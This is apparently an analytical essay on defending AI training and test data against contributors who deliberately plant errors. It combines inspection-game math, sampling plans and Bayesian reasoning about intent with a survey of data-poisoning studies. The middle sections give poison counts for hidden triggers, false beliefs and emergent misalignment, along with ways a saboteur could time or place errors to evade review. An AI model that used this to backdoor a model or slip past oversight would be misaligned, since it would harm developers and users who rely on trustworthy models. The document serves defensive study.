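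The promise to keep checking is hard to honor because a successful deterrent produces few catches to justify its budget. Avenhaus describes how Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half their cost in fines. But if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines. A developer that judged its spot checks by the number of saboteurs they caught would also overlook their deterrent effect. A long contract with an outside reviewer, or a published count of completed reviews, would make it harder to cut the checks quietly.

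Avenhaus suspects that the Munich inspections also had a real flaw, in that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. A review policy has the same flaw if contributors can tell which tasks reviewers will read.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the benefit of being honest. Suppose planting an error carries a 1% chance of the loss L, but honest contributors also have a 0.5% chance of wrongly suffering the same loss. Only the difference of half a percentage point acts as a deterrent, so the required ratio of L to G doubles from 99 to 198.

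### A contributor who can wait

A contributor who submits many batches can choose when to plant errors as well as where. In the game Dresher studied, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections, fewer than the number of periods, and the other side sees each inspection as it happens.

The smallest case has two batches and one review. Suppose the review never misses an error, and the contributor gains 1 for an undetected error and loses 1 if caught. Let p be the chance that the developer reviews the first batch. Planting an error in that batch gives the contributor (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, on average. Waiting gives p on average, because the contributor then plants an error in the second batch only if the developer has already used its review. The two are equal when p is 1/3. The developer should therefore save the review for the second batch twice as often as it uses it on the first, since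 an early review leaves the second batch unprotected.

von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends this to several violations with different rewards, in a game that ends when the inspector catches one. If the inspector commits to its random schedule, the other side behaves legally as long as any inspections remain. Once they run out, it violates the rules in every remaining period, or as often as it wants to. A visible budget that can run out therefore only postpones the sabotage. In the two-batch case, the contributor would wait, and a third of the time the second batch would have no protection.

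If the developer makes a fresh random draw for every batch, the contributor can't use past reviews to predict future ones. The number of reviews may then vary from month to month, which may be awkward for a developer with a fixed staff. Reviewing 500 items from every batch, as in the running example, also works, provided the contributor can't learn partway through a batch which items reviewers have drawn.

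Von Stengel showed that the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the other side intends or how many have already succeeded. A developer never knows about the violations it missed, but it can still follow this schedule. The result holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake.

The inspection schedule depends on what happens to a violator who gets caught. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis imagine a company with 20 truckloads of toxic waste, which it can dump in a river at a rate of one a day, and an inspector who can watch the river on only one of 20 days. The company is penalized if it is caught, but it can carry on dumping. The inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/2. With the same stakes in von Stengel's game, where the first catch ends the game, that probability is only 1/21. A violator who would also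 lose all future opportunities needs much less watching early on. A developer gets this benefit if it removes saboteurs permanently, but not if it only rejects the bad item.

If the developer draws a new sample from each batch, a contributor who plants one error per batch goes undetected through t batches with probability (1 − q)^t, where q is the chance of catching the error in a single batch. In the running example, q is 0.015, and the contributor has an even chance of being caught within about 46 batches. With q = 0.01, it takes 69 batches, and with q = 0.0025 it takes 277. If an AI reviewer read everything and caught 9% of the errors, the contributor's chance of being caught would pass 50% in the eighth batch.

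Planting 46 errors in a single batch carries the same 50% risk of being caught, so spreading them out doesn't in itself make an error safer. If reviewers find one of 46 errors in a single batch, though, they can stop the rest from reaching the model. If the errors are spread over 46 batches, the developer has usually accepted most of them before it catches anyone. On average, about 66 errors would get through before the first catch, because a few contributors last a very long time. About one in twenty contributors would still be undetected after 198 batches.

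At one batch a week, 46 batches take almost a year. Someone who changed projects as often as Fowler did would have to keep planting errors across many projects. The consultant who spent two years on one Yandex project would have had plenty of time.

### What the calculations assume about the contributor

The developer needs only each group's size and miss rate to equalize the chance of catching an error across groups. Judging whether the checks deter anyone also requires knowing what contributors could gain and what they fear losing.

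The catch rate for specialised items is also uncertain, since a test with 20 errors can leave it anywhere between 1% and 24%. Suppose the developer assumes 5% and reads 200 of those items. If the true rate is 1%, the developer has only a 2% chance of detecting any of ten errors there, compared with 0.5% from reading 5% of each group. If the true rate is 24%, the contributor is more likely to be caught on specialised items and so puts the errors in ordinary ones, where the chance of detection is 9.6%. The reallocation is therefore worth making even with a poor estimate, although the developer can't count on the full 9.6%.

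The gain, G, is much harder to estimate. Nobody can assign a monetary value to the motive of the contractor who told Cox about choosing the worst answers. The loss varies too. Removal from one platform may matter little to someone who works for several, as Fowler did, or who has more than one account, and someone about to leave the work anyway has almost nothing to lose.

Deterrence also depends on how often a catch leads to the penalty, because a reviewer may find an error that no one can prove the contributor planted. If only a quarter of catches led to the loss L, the ratio needed to deter a single error at q = 0.01 would rise from 99 to 396.

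Deterrence also depends on what contributors believe about the review. The trainer who thought that only careless people get caught would not be deterred by a good review she had never heard of. Announcing the policy helps, but a contributor who hears that the chance of being caught is 1% may become more willing to cheat.

Avenhaus reports that officials often object to models like these because they treat a state that has signed a treaty as a possible cheat. He answers that showing inspections make compliance worthwhile requires working out what a state would gain by cheating. The same reasoning applies to contributors, although most presumably have no wish to plant errors. For those contributors, the calculation affects only how often their work is reviewed.

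Random selection is least reassuring when an outsider is paying the contributor. Suppose a rival company or a government offered a contributor $100,000 for ten errors that all went undetected, and getting caught would cost the contributor $50,000. To make the offer unattractive, the developer would need at least a two in three chance of catching at least one of the errors. The spot check that gives every error the same chance of being caught has a 9.6% chance. An AI reviewer that read everything and caught 9% of the errors would have a 61% chance, which is still slightly too low.

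## How many planted errors it takes to change a model

The chance of detection rises with D, the number of planted errors, and D has so far been an assumption. Whether a spot check protects the developer depends on how many errors a contributor needs to change a model. Reading 500 items will usually expose a contributor who needs 250 errors, but almost never one who needs only three.

### The most errors a contributor can plant at 5% risk

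Suppose a contributor will accept at most a 5% chance of detection. All D errors escape with probability (1 − q)^D, where q is the catch chance for one error, so the contributor needs

(1 − q)^D ≥ 0.95

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

D ≤ ln(0.95) / ln(1 − q)

For small q, this is roughly 0.051/q. With q = 0.015 it is 3.4, so the contributor can plant three errors. A fourth would raise the risk of detection to 5.9%. The table applies the formula to the detection probabilities from the previous two sections.

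| Review, and where the errors are | Catch chance q | Most errors at 5% risk | Detection of 50 errors | Detection of 250 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read 5% of each group, errors in ordinary items | 0.015 | 3 | 53% | 98% |
| People read 300 ordinary and 200 specialised items, errors in either | 0.01 | 5 | 39% | 92% |
| People read 5% of each group, errors in specialised items | 0.0025 | 20 | 12% | 47% |
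| People read 1% of specialised items, errors in those items | 0.0005 | 102 | 2.5% | 12% |
| AI reads everything and catches 9% | 0.09 | 0 | 99% | over 99.9% |

With the same 500 reviews, a contributor may therefore be able to plant three errors or about a hundred while staying within the risk of detection they will accept. If an AI reviewer catches 9% of errors, they can plant none, because a single error already carries a 9% risk, which is over their limit. Raising that limit to 50% would let them plant about 13 times as many errors under the 500 reviews.

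### A hidden trigger

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a word or phrase that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. Researchers install one by adding "poisoned" examples to the training data, and they have measured how many examples this takes more carefully than they have for any other poisoning goal.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that much text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The trigger worked in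 models of every size with 250 documents, but it did not work with 100.

The 250 documents worked about equally well in the smallest model, where they were 0.0035% of the training text, and the largest, where they were 0.00016%. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data.

Developers mostly use expert data in fine-tuning, a later stage in which a trained model learns from a much smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues also tested this stage by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers, some of which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At every size, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the trigger work more than 80% of the time. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a set 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples.

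The developer's settings mattered much more. The learning rate controls how far each example shifts the model. In sets of 1,000 examples, raising it from the lowest value tested to the highest cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. A contributor could plant 20 in the specialised items of the running example with a risk of being caught of just under 5%.

These results are limited because the largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones and the behaviours were simple. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated behaviours would need more examples. Later training also weakened the triggers. In GPT-3.5-turbo, training on 100 examples of correct behaviour brought the German trigger's success rate below 30%. The team points out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and could include attackers, but says that less research has examined how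 practical this route is than how practical it is to tamper with public web pages.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of clean examples matters too. Fine-tuning a model on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, but when the team added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model responded to the trigger 72% of the time. In another test, 600 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones produced the target behaviour in 77% of responses, while 100 poisoned examples in a set of the same size produced it in 8%. The clean examples probably help the model learn that the behaviour goes with the trigger and not with the task as a whole. A developer who tests one contributor's work separately could therefore find nothing wrong with it.

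The 5,000 examples were also lists of numbers with no visible error, so a reviewer would have had nothing to notice. However, a person could not write such lists by hand. They came from a copy of the model that the team was training.

In preference data, where people mark the better of two answers, researchers have generally poisoned a larger share of the examples. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a trigger meant to work for all harmful requests failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. *PoisonBench* (2024), a set of tests for this kind of attack, poisoned 3% of one preference dataset and 5% of another. In a batch of 10,000 examples, that would be 300 and 500.

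### One false belief

A contributor who plants a wrong drug dose wants the model to repeat that error whenever the subject comes up, without a trigger. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, planted two misreadings in a small, 4-billion-parameter model. The first was that "at most n" means "less than n", and the second was that "the k-th smallest" counts from zero. The training set had 200 examples of each misreading and 1,769 correct examples on other tasks. After training, the share of answers that followed the misreading rose from 12% to 75% for the first and from 5% to 99% for the second. The team also tried more examples but never fewer, so the minimum could be well below 200.

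Overwriting a fact that a model has already learned well seems to take more planted errors. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. After 1,000 statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. After 500 per country, two small models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

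Even a model that gave the false answer did not always use it in decisions. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed rule picked one of eight cities based on a model's yes-or-no answers. The rule picked the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often after the model was trained on false data than after it was trained on truthful data.

A false story about a less familiar subject needed fewer examples. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from Facebook posts that falsely claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The passages made up 1.8% of the training text. Although most of the test questions about the fires did not mention arson, the model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

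*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close in size to the running example, with 100 poisoned ratings of a model's answers mixed into 10,000 ordinary ones. When the model then had to choose between a true and a false statement about financial news, it chose the false one 73% of the time, up from 34%. The poisoning did not make the model state the falsehood in its own words, even with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings in smaller sets.

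Those attackers could only rate what the model wrote, but contributors often write the examples themselves. When Hillel and colleagues wrote the poisoned examples, 200 in a set of 2,000 were enough to make the model repeat an invented fact in 93% of its open-ended answers.

A very small percentage of the training data can still be a large number of documents. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data and raised the number of harmful answers by 4.8%. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the average length that Souly's team used.

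General tests of ability are a poor backup for review because scores barely change when a model is altered in a targeted way. *PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning data for 12 models, and the models' scores on three standard tests moved by one percentage point on average. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, training on false data lowered scores on a broad test by only 0.2 to 0.3 points more than training on truthful data did.

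A developer also can't count on later training to remove the damage. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a poisoned reasoning model gave the attacker's chosen result 81% of the time before further training on clean data and 80% of the time after it. Tian and Rizoiu had more success with training on the true facts, which restored the right answers to direct questions. But in one set of experiments, the corrected models still did no better than chance in the game, while models that received the same extra training but had never learned the falsehoods scored 88%.

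### General loss of quality

Making a model worse across a whole field takes many more errors. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in programming, finance, health and law, with 10% to 90% of each set wrong. In finance, health and law, performance rose steeply as the share of correct examples went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off.

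The paper contradicts itself about smaller shares of errors. Its abstract says that 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically reduces performance, while its results section calls the effect insignificant. Two of the three authors also work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and so has an interest in the answer. Even the lowest share tested amounts to 600 wrong examples, and with q = 0.015, a spot check would almost certainly find at least one of them.

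Preference data follows a similar pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that two common training methods produce worse models as the share of reversed choices grows. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker may need many poisoned examples to mislead this kind of training, but it also cites a later attack that needs only a small, carefully selected subset. The contractor who told Cox about sometimes choosing the worst answer did not select examples this way, and was probably right to doubt that those choices had much effect.

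Training a model on wrong examples in one field can also make it behave badly in unrelated fields, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI varied the share of bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Mild misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the set was subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% was insecure code. At 5%, or 300 examples, the model still passed the behavioural tests, but an internal signal linked to the misbehaviour had already risen.

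A model that passes such tests may still be unsafe. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. A model trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code behaved well on ordinary questions but sometimes gave harmful answers when asked to format them as code.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found that examples also differ in how much harm they do. Training on about 295 bad-advice examples produced roughly as much misbehaviour as training on all 5,900, while 59 were not enough unless the team repeated them. But the 295 examples were the entire training set, so the result doesn't show what they would do among 10,000 good ones. An automatic safety filter also rated all the bad advice as harmful, so these errors would not slip past review. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found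 this kind of misbehaviour consistently in only two of 12 freely downloadable models, and stopping the training earlier usually prevented it.

### A corrupted test set

Developers also use expert data to test models, and a handful of errors can be enough to distort the result. A wrong reference answer changes the score directly, without the model having to learn anything. In a test of T questions, D wrong reference answers can move a model's score by up to D/T. Three of them can move it by at most 0.03 percentage points in a 10,000-question test but by up to three points in a 100-question test, which could reverse the ranking of two similar models. If only one question covers a particular drug interaction, one wrong reference answer is enough to make a dangerous model look safe on that point.

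Small test sets are cheap to review. One full reading of 200 questions costs about $10,500 at the rates assumed earlier. If reviewers miss 70% of errors, one reading would have a 66% chance of catching at least one of three planted errors. A second, independent reading would raise that to 88%.

None of the training experiments varied the number of wrong scoring rubrics, so it is unclear whether a few would change a model's behaviour.

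### Comparing the number needed with the number that escapes

The table below lists the smallest numbers of planted errors that worked in these experiments and the chance that a spot check would detect them in the running example. For general loss of quality, it uses the smallest number tested, whose effect is disputed.

| Aim | Planted examples | Detection if q = 0.015 | Detection if q = 0.0005 |
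|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt a small test set | 1 | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| Hidden trigger, added in fine-tuning | 20 to 90 | 26% to 74% | 1% to 4% |
| One false belief | 100 to 200 | 78% to 95% | 5% to 10% |
| Hidden trigger, added while training from scratch | 250 | 98% | 12% |
| General loss of quality | 600 | over 99.9% | 26% |

The test set is the only case where three or five errors are clearly enough. The experiments on false beliefs all used more. A few examples might teach a model an obscure fact that little else in its training contradicts, or they might have no effect.

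If every item is equally likely to be reviewed and reviewers miss 70% of the errors they read, all the training attacks in the table carry a risk of detection well above 5%. For a contributor to plant 250 errors at a 5% risk, the chance of catching each error would have to be about 0.0002, which at 5% coverage means reviewers would have to miss 99.6% of the errors they read. If the contributor can plant errors in specialised items that almost nobody reviews, most of the attacks become fairly safe for the contributor.

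This comparison assumes that the poisoned examples are as hard to notice as a subtle error, but most were easier to notice. Any reviewer or simple automatic check would catch a German answer to an English question, and some of the examples Chauhan's team used stated the misreading outright. If reviewers noticed every such example they read, q would equal the coverage of 5%. A contributor who wanted to keep the risk of detection to 5% could then plant only one, and planting 50 would raise the risk to 92%.

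A contributor could make the examples subtler, but each one might change the model less, so the attack would need more of them. None of these experiments measured both how many examples an attack needs and how often reviewers miss them. The numbers in the table could therefore be too high or too low for a contributor who hides errors carefully.

The contributor also has to write enough items to hold the planted errors. If 40 people share a batch of 10,000 items equally, each writes 250. Someone who needed to plant 250 errors would have to put one in every item, while someone who needed 20 would have to put them in 8% of their items.

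A developer that decided how many planted errors would be harmful could work out how many items to review. For a 95% chance of detecting at least one of 250 errors, reviewers who miss 70% of the errors in the items they read need to read about 400 items. For 50 errors they need to read about 1,940, at a cost of $102,000, and for 20 errors about 4,640, at a cost of $243,000. These figures apply to ordinary items. If the errors are in the 1,000 specialised items, where reviewers miss 95%, reading all 1,000 once gives only a 92% chance of detecting at least one of 50 errors and a 64% chance for 20.

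## From a found error to a rejected batch or a removed contributor

The detection probabilities so far are the chances that reviewers notice at least one planted error. To be rid of the problem, the developer must also reject the batch and realise that the contributor planted the error on purpose, and it may do neither. If a contributor plants 250 errors in the running example, reviewers almost certainly notice at least one, but they notice fewer than four on average. If the developer takes these for ordinary mistakes, it will correct them, accept the batch and train on the other 246 or so.

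### How many errors honest experts make

A planted error is easy to mistake for an honest one when honest errors are common, and audits of existing datasets suggest that they are. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, cites an estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets are wrong, and a recent audit of 14 Arabic test sets that removed up to 3.1% of the items in each. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, experts rechecked 462 questions that had produced suspicious results and corrected 112, or 3.2% of the whole set. They didn't recheck the rest, so the true error rate could be higher.

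Harder material contains many more errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists, mostly academics. Its organisers had other experts check samples of 200 questions and let the original writers reply. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) puts the final disagreement rate at 15.4%, and at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health.

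Outside audits of the same test found more. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked only the 98 of 202 physics questions that a leading model had failed on every attempt, and found defects in 86. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, passed only 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. They revised 1,143, sometimes changing only the worked solution, and could not settle the other 689.

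The pattern is similar in mathematics. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that after expert mathematicians reviewed several hundred problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, together 42% of the set.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary expert data. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong reference answer passes that filter easily, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong. But its reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, and reviewers of training data may be just as rushed.

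Published research also contains many errors. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 AI papers, and at least one in 99.2% of them. People checked 316 of these flags and confirmed 83%. Most of the mistakes were minor, but 24% to 36% of the papers, depending on the venue, had a flag for something that might affect the results. These figures are per paper, so they don't convert directly into a rate per training example.

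The rest of this section assumes that 3% of items contain an honest error. This rate is reasonable for routine work but may be too low for the hardest subjects.

### Ten planted errors among 300 honest ones

At an honest error rate of 3%, the batch of 10,000 contains 300 honest errors. The sample of 500 includes about 15 of them, and reviewers notice 4.5 on average. Ten planted errors raise that average by 0.15.

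A developer might hope to see the planted errors as a rise in the overall error rate, from 3.0% to 3.1%. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the number of items needed to tell a rate p₁ from a lower known rate p₀:

n ≈ [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The two constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real rise. Telling a 20% error rate from a 10% one requires checking only 102 items. Telling 3.1% from 3.0% requires about 253,000, or 25 times the batch size, even if reviewers catch every error. If they miss 70% of errors, they see rates of 0.93% and 0.90%, and the number rises to about 861,000.

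Even finding every error in the batch wouldn't settle whether any were deliberate. If each item has a 3% chance of an honest error, a batch of 10,000 will have 300 honest errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 17. A total of 310 errors would therefore give a reviewer no reason to think the batch unusual.

### What a higher acceptance number costs

An acceptance number (c) of zero means rejecting a batch if reviewers find a single error. If honest errors are this common, reviewers find none in only about 1% of honest batches, so the developer would reject nearly every batch.

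To see what other values do, let μ be the average number of errors that reviewers find, which is q times the total number of honest and planted errors in the batch. The number they find in a particular sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, so

P(accept) ≈ Σ e^(−μ) μ^i / i!

where the sum runs from i = 0 to c. With no planted errors, μ is 4.5. With 100, it is 6.

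| Planted errors, besides 300 honest ones | Reviewers notice at least one planted error | Developer rejects if c = 0 | Developer rejects if c = 4 | Developer rejects if c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 99% | 47% | 4% |
| 10 | 14% | 99% | 50% | 5% |
| 100 | 78% | over 99% | 71% | 15% |
| 250 | 98% | over 99% | 91% | 44% |

To accept 95% of satisfactory batches, the usual standard, the developer has to set c at 8. Ten planted errors then raise the chance of rejection by less than one percentage point. With 100 planted errors, reviewers notice at least one 78% of the time, but the developer still accepts the batch 85% of the time.

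Rejection need not mean throwing the work away. Under rectification, which *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes, inspectors read every remaining item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones. The average number of items they read is

n + (1 − P(accept)) × (N − n)

For honest batches in the running example, this comes to about 9,900 items with c = 0, at a cost of $519,000 per batch. The cost falls to about $260,000 with c = 4 and $46,000 with c = 8. An acceptance number of zero therefore amounts to ordering a full review. A full review does improve detection, since it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten planted errors, but a developer who could afford it would not need the sample.

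A larger sample would separate good batches from bad ones more sharply, but it may have to be much larger. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example with a batch of 500 items in which 5% defective is acceptable. A plan that seldom accepts a batch with 15% defective needs a sample of 51, while one that accepts a batch with 8% defective just as seldom needs 226. In the running example, reviewers who miss 70% of errors would have to read about 9,700 items to tell a batch with 100 planted errors from an honest one, at the two risks used in NIST's formula.

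Since counting errors is such a weak test for sabotage, the developer has to examine the errors themselves and who made them.

### How much one error says about its author

Suppose that 1 contributor in 1,000 is malicious, and that a spot check finds a serious error in the work of 30% of malicious contributors and 10% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 contributors, 100 are malicious, and reviewers find an error from 30 of them. The other 99,900 are honest, and reviewers find an error from 9,990 of those. Only 30 of the 10,020 people with a find are malicious, or about 0.3%. In symbols,

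P(malicious | find) = (0.001 × 0.30) / (0.001 × 0.30 + 0.999 × 0.10) ≈ 0.003

Finding the error triples the probability that the contributor is a saboteur, but that probability started so low that the contributor is still almost certainly honest. The starting probability is a guess, since nobody knows how many contributors want to sabotage a model. If it were 1 in 100, finding the same error would raise it to about 3%.

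The 30% and 10% fit the running example fairly well. If 40 people each write 250 of the 10,000 items and 3% of those items contain an honest error, reviewers find at least one error in the work of about 11% of honest contributors. For a contributor who has also planted 16 errors, the chance that reviewers find at least one error is 30%. A contributor who planted only three would be even harder to distinguish from an honest one.

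In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They objected to 29% of the smallest planted errors, which were off by two points. The study concerns single items and not people.

How strongly a found error suggests deliberate planting depends heavily on the honest error rate. The table below keeps the 40 contributors, the 16 planted errors and the starting probability of 1 in 1,000.

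| Items with an honest error | Honest contributors with a find | Saboteurs with a find | Chance that someone with a find is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.1% | 22% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 11% | 30% | 0.3% |
| 15% | 43% | 55% | 0.1% |

At an honest error rate of 15%, close to the organisers' estimate for Humanity's Last Exam, finding an error is almost no evidence of intent. At 0.3%, it is much stronger evidence, and a rule that allowed no errors in the sample would pass 64% of honest batches instead of 1%. Reducing honest errors therefore also helps against sabotage. One simple way to reduce them is to make contributors explain their answers in full. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of questions written by experts at a workshop, several contributors found mistakes in their own questions while writing out the solutions.

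### Patterns in a contributor's work

Some honest contributors are careless, so an honest contributor who has made one error is more likely to make another. Multiplying the odds of malice by the same factor for every error found can therefore overstate the probability of malice. If each error tripled the odds, seven errors would raise that probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 69%.

Suppose that 5% of honest contributors are careless and that reviewers find a serious error in 80% of their batches. The other honest contributors make few enough errors that the average across all honest contributors is 10%. If reviewers then find an error in seven consecutive batches from the same person, that person is almost certainly careless. The probability of malice is about 1 in 48,000, far lower than before anyone had checked, because a sensible saboteur would plant few errors.

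The contractor who told Cox about choosing the worst answers, and at other times choosing at random, would probably have looked merely careless.

The pattern in a contributor's errors is more informative than their number. Suppose a doctor's work contains five errors and all five favour drugs from one company. If honest errors were equally likely to favour any of 20 companies, all five would favour the same one about once in 160,000 times. If half of all saboteurs left such a pattern, seeing it would raise the probability of malice from 0.3% to over 99%.

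Honest errors are rarely that independent, though. The doctor may have trained at a hospital that prescribes that company's drugs, or may have learned an outdated rule and applied it every time. If 1 in 100 honest contributors with five errors had an innocent reason for all five to point the same way, the probability of malice would be only about 13%. That probability depends almost entirely on how common innocent reasons are, which a developer can estimate only by investigating many such cases.

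A contributor who holds a false belief should repeat the error wherever the subject comes up. A doctor who writes the right dose in 30 ordinary examples and the wrong one in three specialised examples knows the right dose. The three errors could be sabotage or slips in difficult work, so the developer would want to know whether they resemble each other and whether anyone gains from them.

How deceptive an error looks is a poor guide to whether it was deliberate. Zhai and colleagues sorted the defects they found in Humanity's Last Exam into 19 kinds, including reasoning that looks correct but contains a subtle flaw, and wrong content stated with unjustified confidence. Depending on the subject, about 70% to 97% of the defects in the final answers were wrong answers rather than vague or incomplete ones. Most of the people who wrote these questions presumably believed what they wrote. A confident,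 plausible but wrong paragraph in a training example could easily be an honest mistake too.

### Reading everything by anyone with a find

After a find, the developer can gather more evidence by reading the rest of that contributor's work. In the running example, a spot check of an honest batch produces finds from about four of the 40 contributors. Reading the rest of those four contributors' work takes about 1,000 more reviews and costs about $53,000, twice the cost of the spot check but a tenth of the cost of a full review.

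This is a sensible use of money if the aim is to remove errors, because people with one known error tend to have others. Reviewers learn less about intent from it. A full reading of 250 items finds an average of 2.25 errors in an ordinary honest contributor's work, and about seven if the contributor has also planted 16. If reviewers find seven, the probability of malice rises from 0.1% to 2.4%, including the effect of the first find. Allowing for careless contributors would lower that figure. The main benefit is that reviewers then have seven errors to compare.

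Because so few people are involved, the developer can also use better reviewers than it could afford for the whole batch. Ansari and colleagues matched each physics problem to an auditor who worked in that subfield. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam looked for features that faulty questions shared, such as an author with a low acceptance rate, and then searched the set for similar questions. They did not use an author's record to judge the author's motives.

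If a contributor plants only errors of a kind that reviewers miss, a follow-up review may find no errors, and the developer could then trust that contributor more than before.

### Honest people who get removed

In the example, removing every contributor whose work contained a detected error would remove about 333 honest contributors for every saboteur. Making a mistake is not against the rules, so a developer who finds an error still has to establish why it happened. Removing people for using AI is simpler because using it is itself against the rules.

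The first reviewer may also be wrong. In *IslamicTurathBench*, 350 of the 462 suspicious questions turned out to be sound. For biology, chemistry and health questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the disagreement rate would have been 25% instead of 18% if one expert's dissent had been enough. So more than a quarter of the questions that a single expert would have rejected were upheld after other reviewers and the question's author were consulted. Phan and colleagues describe cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Contributors with rare knowledge, which is what developers pay specialists for, are especially at risk of being wrongly accused in this way.

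Automatic checks can be even less reliable. Ansari and colleagues had experts examine 250 physics questions on which the grading system had rejected all of a model's answers. The model was at fault in only 12 cases. In 143 the question or reference answer was defective, and in 95 the system had failed to recognise a correct answer, sometimes because it was the same formula written differently. If the model had been a contributor, it would have been wrongly blamed in 238 of the 250 cases.

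How sure a developer should be before it removes someone depends on what each mistake costs. If H is the harm a saboteur would go on to do and C is the cost of removing an honest person, removal is worthwhile when the probability of malice exceeds

C / (C + H)

Suppose H is $1 million, as in the earlier example, and replacing a contributor costs the developer $20,000. The threshold is then about 2%. A contributor with a single found error, at 0.3%, is well below it. The contributor with seven errors, at 2.4%, is above it, so removing them would save the developer money on average, even though they are almost 98% likely to be honest. Including the contributor's own loss, the $50,000 in future earnings assumed earlier, raises the threshold to 6.5%.

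Besides weakening deterrence, frequent wrongful removals would give contributors a reason to hide their honest errors instead of reporting them.

Milder measures need less evidence. The developer can keep the contributor's work out of the training data until someone has read it, or assign them tasks in subjects that its reviewers know well. An AI model could read the contributor's other 240 or so items for under $600, at the prices paid in the tests on scientific papers. The developer can also ask for a source, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did when they let authors reply. An honest specialist who was right can often prove it, though a saboteur can invent an excuse.
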